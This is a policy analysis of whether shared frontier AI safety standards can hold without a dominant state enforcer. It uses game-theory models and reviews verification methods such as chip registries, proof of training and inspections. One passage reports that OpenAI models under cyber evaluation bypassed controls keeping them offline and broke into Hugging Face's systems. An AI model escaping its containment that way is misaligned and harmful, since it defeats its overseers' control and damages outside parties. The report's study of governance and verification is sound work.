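# Whether Frontier AI Safety Standards Need a Dominant Enforcer

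## What a shared safety standard is and who could uphold it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The few companies that build such models, the leading developers, are mostly American, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A safety standard for frontier models is a rule on how developers build, test, secure or release them, with a way to judge whether a developer has followed it. Governments and companies have already written many such standards, but a national law reaches a foreign developer only if the developer wants something from that country, usually customers. A shared standard would cover the leading developers wherever they are.

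International rules have often depended on one dominant state that was willing to pay for them or to punish those who broke them. No state is likely to be able to do this for frontier AI, because the two countries that build the strongest models, the United States and China, are rivals. Can common standards hold without such an enforcer?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and outside researchers later investigated the attack. Calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards grew more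 urgent afterwards, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

### The four parts of a standard

A working standard consists of a rule, a test of how well a model or developer meets it, a finding on whether the developer has complied, and a consequence. For example, a rule might forbid developers from releasing a frontier model until someone has tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack computer networks.

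The rule has to specify which models it covers. One common measure is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, reports that South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, alongside a model's capability and social impact, and that a Chinese framework has a special tier for systems near the same level. The rule also has to specify when it starts to apply. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a duty to test before release would not yet have applied to it.

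*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a real example of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one exercise, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another exercise, it had to turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting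 the attacks.

Scores like these can show whether a model meets a standard only if someone has set a rule beforehand, and Kimi K3 could pass or fail depending on the rule. The institutes reported that the model performs significantly below the strongest models, but also that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. It would fail a rule against releasing any model with that ability, but pass one that concerns only the strongest models. Moonshot could also dispute a failing grade, since the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker.

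The consequence might be an order to delay release, a fine, or a market-access sanction, which bars the products of those who do not comply from a market. The two institutes attached no consequence to their results. They published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run it, by 27 July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw it or control who uses it, and users can remove its safeguards. A penalty imposed after that may deter later releases, but it cannot make the weights private again.

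American policy in 2026 has a similar gap. In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary and, as GCSP notes, rejects mandatory licensing. As of August it did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers do accept outside tests voluntarily. UK AISI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, were among those who tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But under a voluntary arrangement, the developer largely decides what to do after a bad result.

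### Why the consequence is hard to supply between states

Within a country, a regulator can fine a company, and courts and police can enforce the fine. No government has that power over states. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. If a state breaks a shared standard, or lets its companies break it, the consequences have to come from other states, from companies and customers, or from the inconvenience of following different rules from everyone else.

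A few terms from economics and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) help explain why states may break a rule they all want. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. Globeistan's *The world without hegemony* recounts that scholars have described American naval power as a public good because it secures the seas for everyone. Safety from AI-assisted attacks is also partly a public good. If careful testing keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, people are safer even in countries that tested nothing.

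Public goods invite free riding, in which a party benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. The fear that others will free ride can be enough to stop a party from holding back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, since beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and objects that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough.

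In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but if both break it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Suppose two rival developers are deciding whether to test thoroughly before release. A developer that skips the tests reaches customers first if its rival tests, and avoids losing customers if its rival skips them too. So both skip the tests, although each would prefer that both test. The strength of the temptation depends on the payoffs and on whether the two expect to deal with each other again.

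A coordination game has no such temptation because each party wants to do what the others do, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. Developers that report to several governments would probably gain from a single format for test results and would have little reason to abandon it. Holding back a profitable model that has failed the test is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A single standard can involve both problems, and an arrangement that easily settles the format may not work when a developer has to give up revenue.

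### Four possible sources of enforcement

A hegemon is a state strong enough to uphold international rules largely alone, by paying for them or by punishing those who break them. According to Globeistan's summary, scholars generally expect a hegemon to keep the peace with its armed forces, anchor the world economy, or spread ideas that others adopt, and some expect all three. This arrangement depends on one state's goodwill, and the economist Danny Quah warns that a benevolent hegemon that turns into a bad actor can do harm with the same overwhelming power. *Incentives, not Power* (Quah, 2026) argues that it is becoming less possible for any single state to supply order for everyone else.

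A great-power cartel is a small group of powerful states that agree on rules, restrain one another and impose the rules on other states. Its members have to watch each other because none can command the others. Outsiders face much the same pressure as they would from a hegemon. For AI, the obvious members are the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to further talks on AI safety. Quah's doubt applies to this arrangement too.

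Under generalised consent, states keep rules without a dominant enforcer because most of them accept the rules as useful or rightful. Quah (2021), in *Not Zero Sum*, defines world order, without mentioning an enforcer, as a community of nations with a shared understanding of the norms, conventions and rules that guide their behaviour. A state that breaks such a rule may lose its reputation or the cooperation of others, but it may accept those losses if it expects a large advantage from breaking the rule.

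Emergent coordination is common practice that arises from many separate decisions, without a negotiated agreement. Quah (2024), in *Economic Principles for A New World Order of Multipolarity and Multilateralism*, proposes mechanisms for what he calls inadvertent cooperation, which requires only that each nation pursue its own interest. The similar thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korea and China could be a small example, if lawmakers chose them separately or copied a familiar number for convenience. But agreeing on a threshold is easy, and it is not evidence that anyone will hold back a model that crosses it.

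These arrangements can be combined, because making a rule and enforcing it are separate jobs. A technical body might write a test, a state with a large market might require it of everyone who sells there, and other states might then copy the requirement to save themselves the work. The internet has long separated the two jobs. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that the internet has no central governing body, and that a loose collection of organisations sets the protocols by which networks exchange traffic, with limited involvement from governments. Enforcement is nearly automatic, since a network that ignores the protocols cuts itself off from the others.

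Kerry and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer many overlapping bodies for AI over a single global agency like the one UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have called for. They concede that AI raises a much broader set of policy questions than connecting networks does, and that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy later. The incentives also differ, because a network operator who departs from the protocols suffers at once, while a developer who releases an unsafe model may profit as other people suffer.

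### Who is at the frontier

At the end of 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several test results into one index, listed only Anthropic and OpenAI models in its top five on 27 October, with Google next. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Other main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, while the leading American models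 are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks to measure general capability. It does not measure whether a model is dangerous or how well its safeguards work, and its estimates are imprecise. In April Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, but their margins of error overlapped. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and suggested that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor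 of two.

UK AISI instead measured a particular danger, cyber capability. In July 2026 it found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that test specific skills, and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It warns against inferring anything about other capabilities. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from November and February, but this does not show how soon an open model would match the much larger jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made by April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October, but it used Epoch's own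 index, so the two figures do not by themselves show that the gap has widened.

Comparisons by country give similar results over a longer period. According to Epoch AI data through December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a 2.7% gap in performance, which Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) presented as near parity, but a performance gap that small can still correspond to a lag of half a year. Artificial Analysis saw the open-weight gap grow from 3 points to 12 in October, but it revised its index at the same time, so the new tests may account for part of the change.

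On most of these estimates, if a standard bound only American developers, Chinese developers would match their capabilities in about half a year, often with open weights. That lag might change if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones, for instance by training on the output of American models. If that is right, American restraint would slow Chinese progress somewhat too, and China would gain less from free riding on it than the current lag suggests.

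## When it pays to break a standard and when it pays to keep it

A shared standard needs an enforcer only if some party would gain by breaking it. Whether anyone would gain depends on the rule, so two standards for the same models can need very different amounts of enforcement.

### Coordination and collaboration

In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982; reprinted with slight changes in *Why Nations Cooperate*, 1990), Stein asked when purely self-interested states would give up deciding independently. Often they have no reason to, because each already gets what it most wants by acting alone. Stein identified two situations in which they do have a reason, and the two call for different kinds of rules.

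In a coordination problem, the parties want to avoid the same bad outcome and could do so in more than one way. International aviation rules require every flight control centre to have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not speak the local language. A pilot and a controller who both speak Spanish may use Spanish, while those with no other language in common can fall back on English. A pilot who refused to learn English would endanger their own aircraft. Stein calls such rules self-enforcing, because a party that departs from them hurts itself before anyone else responds. A state that does depart from one usually does so openly, because it wants to push the others towards a different rule.

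The typical collaboration problem is a prisoner's dilemma, and Stein's main example is arms control. Because secret cheating is tempting, an agreement has to define cheating, and each party has to be confident that it would spot a breach quickly. Arms treaties therefore contain long provisions on monitoring, which a common railway gauge doesn't need.

A self-enforcing rule can still be hard to agree on if the parties prefer different versions of it. Stein imagines two cars meeting at a crossing. Letting Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would prevent collisions just as well as giving way to the right, but it would always favour Cadillac drivers. He says the allocation of radio frequencies was in practice "coordination for the powerful". States claimed any free frequency within agreed bands and then registered it, which suited those that had started broadcasting early. As the bands filled up,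 developing countries demanded a planned allocation instead.

In cases like these, power tends to determine which of several workable rules the parties adopt. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, recalls the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think. A party that loses little from having no common rule can hold out for the one it prefers. The others may then be better off accepting that rule than having none, so the strongest party may write a rule that needs no enforcer afterwards.

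Agreeing on a common format for incident reports is mostly a coordination problem, as it is for test results. But a developer can gain by breaking a duty to report incidents, because hiding an embarrassing one avoids bad publicity and perhaps a fine.

Pre-release tests pose a coordination problem in choosing the tasks and scoring, and a collaboration problem in delaying models that fail. Governments could agree on the tasks and scoring, although the choice would favour some developers. A test of whether a developer can withdraw its model after release would fail every open-weight model, including most of the leading Chinese ones. A test of the ability to attack computer networks would currently weigh most heavily on American developers, whose models score highest.

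A limit on training, such as a cap on the computation a developer may use for one model, is almost entirely a collaboration problem. The developer that exceeds the cap gets a more capable model, and everyone shares the added risk. The breach may also go unnoticed as long as the developer uses the model only internally.

### What keeps a party from cheating

Suppose countries A and B have agreed that no developer may release a frontier model before it passes a common test. Each government can enforce this or quietly let its developers skip the test. The numbers below are illustrative and measure how much each country values each outcome, with A's number first.

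| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they make this choice only once, A does better by cheating, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same is true for B, so both cheat and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

Repetition can change this. Suppose they face the same choice in every period, and each stops complying for good once it notices that the other has cheated. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a country values the next period's gains against today's. Let L be the number of periods before the other country notices cheating. Write T for the payoff from cheating alone (5), R for mutual compliance (3) and P for mutual cheating (1). A country that complies gets R in every period. A country that cheats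 gets T for L periods and P in every period after that. Complying is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^L/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If B notices cheating after one period, A complies as long as δ is at least 0.5. If B takes four periods to notice, δ has to be at least about 0.84. With periods of three months, L = 4 means cheating stays hidden for a year, and the agreement holds only if the countries value a gain a year from now at least half as much as the same gain today.

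Faster detection therefore has the same effect as greater patience, and methods that shorten detection time can partly replace an enforcer. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models international institutions as an investment that speeds up the game. An institution can make the rules explicit or publish a list of violators, so that other states recognise a breach and respond sooner.

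The discount factor also reflects the chance that the arrangement will end for some other reason. Suppose a country values next period's gains at 0.9 of today's but sees a 20% chance in each period that the agreement will collapse. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is high enough to sustain cooperation if detection takes one period but too low if it takes four. Stein doubts that repetition alone can often sustain cooperation in international politics, because the parties must expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, while states can disappear and the stakes are often so high that a state will not risk being exploited. A government that expects one country to gain a decisive lead in AI soon might also be unwilling to take that risk, since it would expect few later rounds that mattered.

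The formula also assumes that a cheater's payoff falls to 1 once the other side retaliates, but a developer that has trained a stronger model in secret may keep part of its lead. If the cheating country still gets 2.5 per period after retaliation, the right-hand side rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and δ has to be about 0.95 when detection takes four periods. If it gets 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough to deter cheating.

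Rivalry can also remove the incentive to comply. Stein points out that the parties to a prisoner's dilemma share a common interest only if they care about their own payoffs. If each cares only about being ahead of the other, mutual compliance and mutual cheating are equally good, because the gap between their payoffs is zero in both cases. Most rivals probably care about both. If each country subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the δ needed with one-period detection rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. Whether an agreement between the United States and China could last depends heavily on how much they care about being ahead of each other in AI.

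An outside penalty can work even if the countries meet only once. If a cheater receives a penalty F with probability q, cheating while the other country complies is worth 5 − qF on average, which is no better than complying once qF ≥ 2. F must therefore be at least 4 if the punisher catches and penalises half of all cheaters, and at least 20 if it catches and penalises one in ten. A penalty of this size also makes complying the better choice when the other country cheats, since cheating then gains only 1.

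Penalties too small to deter cheating on their own can still help sustain an agreement that relies on repeated interaction. If a cheater expects a penalty of 1 in the period when it cheats and none later, the δ needed with one-period detection falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A hegemon could impose this penalty, but so could several countries by closing their markets to the offender. However, a country that blocks a popular AI product annoys its own users and companies, while every country benefits from the deterrent, so each would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

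### The smallest group that gains

The same problem arises with safety. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little of it because each developer pays for safety measures that benefit everyone. They distinguish safety from the resources needed to produce it, such as computing power and skilled researchers. These resources are scarce, and whoever controls them can keep others from using them.

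States and companies supply some public goods without an enforcer. The economist Mancur Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined k as the smallest number of people who gain by restraining themselves together even if nobody else shows restraint. Scholars of international relations call a coalition of that size a k-group.

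For example, suppose there are ten countries, and each one that keeps a safety standard gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each country that keeps the standard also gives up 2.5. A country that complies alone ends up 1.5 worse off. Two that comply together are each 0.5 worse off, and three are each 0.5 better off, so k is 3. The other seven countries gain 3 each without complying. The three that comply may resent this, but they are still better off than if nobody complied.

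Each of the three members is also tempted to leave. A member that stops complying while the other two continue gets 2 instead of 0.5. The other two would then lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop as well is believable. The earlier formula applies with T = 2, R = 0.5 and P = 0. The members keep complying if δ^L is at least 0.75, which requires a δ of at least 0.75 if they notice a departure after one period and about 0.93 if they need four.

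A fourth member would raise everyone's payoff but make the threat less believable. If one of the four left, the other three would still gain 0.5 each by continuing, so stopping would hurt them.

The members could also try to deny some of the benefits to a country that leaves. Stone and colleagues include this option in their model and assume that exclusion has a cost. In the three-country example, a member would gain nothing by leaving if the others could withhold three quarters of the benefit it would otherwise enjoy. In AI, members could withhold access to their markets or warnings about newly found software flaws, but not the general reduction in risk that comes from their own caution.

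With a hegemon, k is 1. If one country is so large that its own compliance is worth 3 to it, it gains 0.5 by complying alone and needs no threats or promises from others. The theory of hegemonic stability, which attributes international order to one dominant state, relies on a case like this. According to Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, critics have challenged the theory's assumptions about privileged groups and about whether the goods are public at all. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline may even leave states as a whole better off and distribute the gains more fairly. He concluded that cooperation under a hegemon is only a special case of international cooperation.

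A weaker leader may also produce a different kind of agreement. In the model by Stone and colleagues, the largest state proposes how much each member should contribute, and the others then choose their contributions. A very large leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leader forms a broad coalition whose members contribute little. If this held for AI, a decline in American dominance would make a shared standard more widely accepted but less demanding. However, the model has a single leader that always moves first, so it does not describe two rival leaders that disagree about what the standard should require.

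### Hazards set by the least careful party

The ten-country example assumes that each country adds the same benefit, however many others take part. This assumption fails in Schelling's whaling example. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, the whales disappear anyway, and the other whalers gain nothing by holding back, however many of them do. Whether restraint pays then depends on how many ships remain outside the group that limits its catch.

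Blomquist and colleagues call a similar situation a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in any country could create risks for all of them. In the ten-country example, suppose that the danger disappears only if every country complies, and that each then receives a benefit of 10, or 7.5 after costs. If one refuses, the other nine lose 2.5 each. Here k is 10, so a smaller group can achieve nothing.

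But free riding also disappears. A country that left the full group would give up 7.5 and get 0. The only reason to hold back is doubt about whether the others will comply. Stein calls this an assurance game and gives the example of extradition. Some states extradite suspects on informal assurances that other states will do the same, while some insist on a treaty. In such cases, reliable information can be enough without punishment. But every party has to see the danger in much the same way. A government may refuse if it considers the risk small or expects the damage to fall on other countries.

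Some AI hazards depend mostly on the least careful developer. Once one developer publishes the weights of a model that can attack computer networks, criminals can use it however careful the other developers are. Other hazards depend more on each developer's own precautions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation run by OpenAI, and better controls at OpenAI could have prevented that even if every other developer had been careless. Each careful developer removes some of the risk of such accidents, so even a small group can reduce it.

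A small group of developers can gain time by keeping a standard, even if others publish their models' weights. If the leading American developers withheld a dangerous cyber capability, UK AISI's estimates suggest that defenders might have four to seven months to repair vulnerable software before an open-weight model caught up. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly defenders can make those repairs.

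Blomquist and colleagues also describe "single best-shot" goods, which one successful effort can supply to everyone. A better method of proving that a system behaves as intended might be an example. One rich country or company could pay for the research, and nobody would have to police the others. But whoever discovers the method might not want to share it. Research into how models work internally can improve oversight and also help developers build more capable systems, so a government may hesitate to give the results to a rival.

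### Models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of developers who cut safety to win. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

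Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If e is 0.4, the risk falls to 50%.

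Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which is close to the model's full-enmity case. If the rivals mind each other's success less, the same lead leaves more room for caution in the model.

Additional teams raise the risk of disaster because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teams have full enmity and full information, the average chance of avoiding disaster falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five.

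Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information increases the danger. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 under the same assumptions, and disaster follows half the time. When both teams know both capabilities, disaster follows two thirds of the time on average. A team that knows the exact gap can work out how much safety it has to give up to close it. This complicates the case for openness between rivals. Evidence that a rival is running its tests makes compliance more attractive in the repeated game, but evidence that the rival has nearly caught up could encourage both to reduce safety.

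In the race model, teams compete once for a single prize and cannot make agreements or punish each other. The model fits best if the first developer to reach some level of capability settles the contest. Companies that release competing models every few months are closer to the repeated game, at least while none of them expects a decisive win.

A more recent analysis is more pessimistic about repetition. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper, treats AI development as a dilemma with many players. It lists five conditions that together produce a lasting failure to cooperate:

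- several independent parties
- a yes-or-no choice that can harm others
- a gain from defecting whatever the others do
- an outcome that is worse for everyone than joint restraint
- obstacles to enforcement

Dasdan argues that AI meets all five and compares badly with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, partly because it is harder to verify, cheaper to enter and hard to separate into civilian and military uses. As evidence, Dasdan cites the Russia-Ukraine war, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons.

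That is weak evidence about peacetime standards, since countries already at war have unusually strong reasons to use every weapon they can. The fifth condition also assumes much of the conclusion, because anyone applying the framework must first decide that enforcement is difficult, and how difficult it is depends on the standard. Checking whether a rival's developers publish test results is probably much easier for a government than finding a secret training run.

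## How rivals could tell whether a standard is being kept

A state that relies on retaliation, sanctions or reputation to uphold a standard must first detect a breach, and slow detection lets a cheater gain more. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Regulators do this within their own countries, but a check between rivals has to withstand a stronger opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that the cheater may be a state that spends billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

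*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer-reviewed, divides verification into two tasks, confirming that what a country declares about its large-scale use of AI chips is true and confirming that it has left nothing out. A method can do one of these well without helping with the other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a preprint, rates the readiness of 20 methods as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

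### Chips and data centres

Governments could ask chip makers and sellers to report every transfer of an advanced AI chip to a registry, and could then compare the reports with customs data. Ansari rates trade-data analysis as deployable now and registries as near-term. Transfers are easier to track because so few companies make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

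Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Ownership data don't show where the chips are, however, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15% of them.

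Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions with strong protection against tampering still require research.

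Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This figure comes from a single open analysis, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and concealment would make even larger ones harder to find.

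Electricity records offer another check, if utilities share them, because data centres draw a large, steady load, though so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives its false-alarm rate.

Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the rule. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They need only three days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing the higher threshold. They will also become less useful over time, because thresholds will have to fall as better algorithms reduce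 the computation needed for a given capability.

### Training runs and test results

A verifier checking a training run wants to know how much computation the developer used and whether the run was the one the developer declared. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies could provide such a check from their billing records, at least for developers who rent chips from them. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers measured that accuracy with cooperative operators and have not systematically tested the software against uncooperative ones.

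Proof of training would give stronger evidence. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used between snapshots. It gives the verifier a cryptographic hash of each snapshot, a short code that commits the developer to the snapshot without revealing it. The verifier later picks a segment of the run, repeats the training from one snapshot and checks that the result matches the next. Ansari says this method still requires research and development, as do meters built into chips to count their operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

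Monitoring devices outside the chips could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic, and the record would be raw evidence for later checks. The gateway would not help find undeclared data centres.

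Test results are easiest to verify for open-weight models, since any government with enough hardware can download the weights and repeat the test. With a closed model, a rival can repeat only the tests that an ordinary customer could run. Government institutes may need deeper access and security clearances for the most sensitive tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that institutes may get these only for models developed in their own country. If so, they would have to accept each other's results.

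Trusted execution environments, sealed areas within a chip, might eventually reduce the need for trust. They could certify that a particular test ran on a given model and produced a given score, without revealing the model's weights. Ansari says this also requires research, since current versions on AI chips do not support workloads spread over several chips. Even a verified score has limited meaning, because small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

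### Security and use inside the company

A standard may also require developers to protect their models' weights from theft. Auditors would examine a developer's computer security, buildings and staff vetting. Inspectors already do similar work in other hazardous industries, such as American nuclear power. RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company met the third, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. An auditor from the developer's own country could repeat that assessment, now two years old, with existing methods. Using an auditor from a rival state would be riskier, because the details that show how well the weights are protected could also help that state steal them.

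A company's internal use of a model, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, is the hardest of these things to observe because outsiders have no product to test. The closest technical method is one that Baker and colleagues propose for known data centres. Sensors measure power use, the verifier uses the readings to estimate how much computation took place, and the developer has to account for all of it. If the estimate is 100 units and the developer can document 60 for training and 30 for serving customers, it still has to explain the other 10.

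Such accounting can show how much computation internal models used, but little about what they did or how well the company controlled them. That evidence would probably have to come from people, such as whistleblowers, employees who agree to interviews, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-level access). Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

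### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, so an agreement both sides want fails.

In the earlier example, countries A and B each get 3 per period if both comply, 1 if both cheat, and 5 for cheating alone. Suppose δ is 0.8. If the countries watch each other only from a distance and take four periods to notice cheating, the agreement fails because it needs a δ of at least 0.84. Inspections that reveal cheating after one period could make it hold, but they also expose secrets. Let s be the net reduction in each country's payoff from this exposure in every period while inspections continue. The agreement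 then needs a δ of at least 2/(4 − s), so it holds only if s is 1.5 or less. If s is 1.6, it fails with or without inspections, although both countries would still prefer mutual compliance under inspection, which gives each 1.4 per period, to mutual cheating.

Both governments and companies have resisted inspection in the past. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites and other means that needed no access to the other side's territory. In the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

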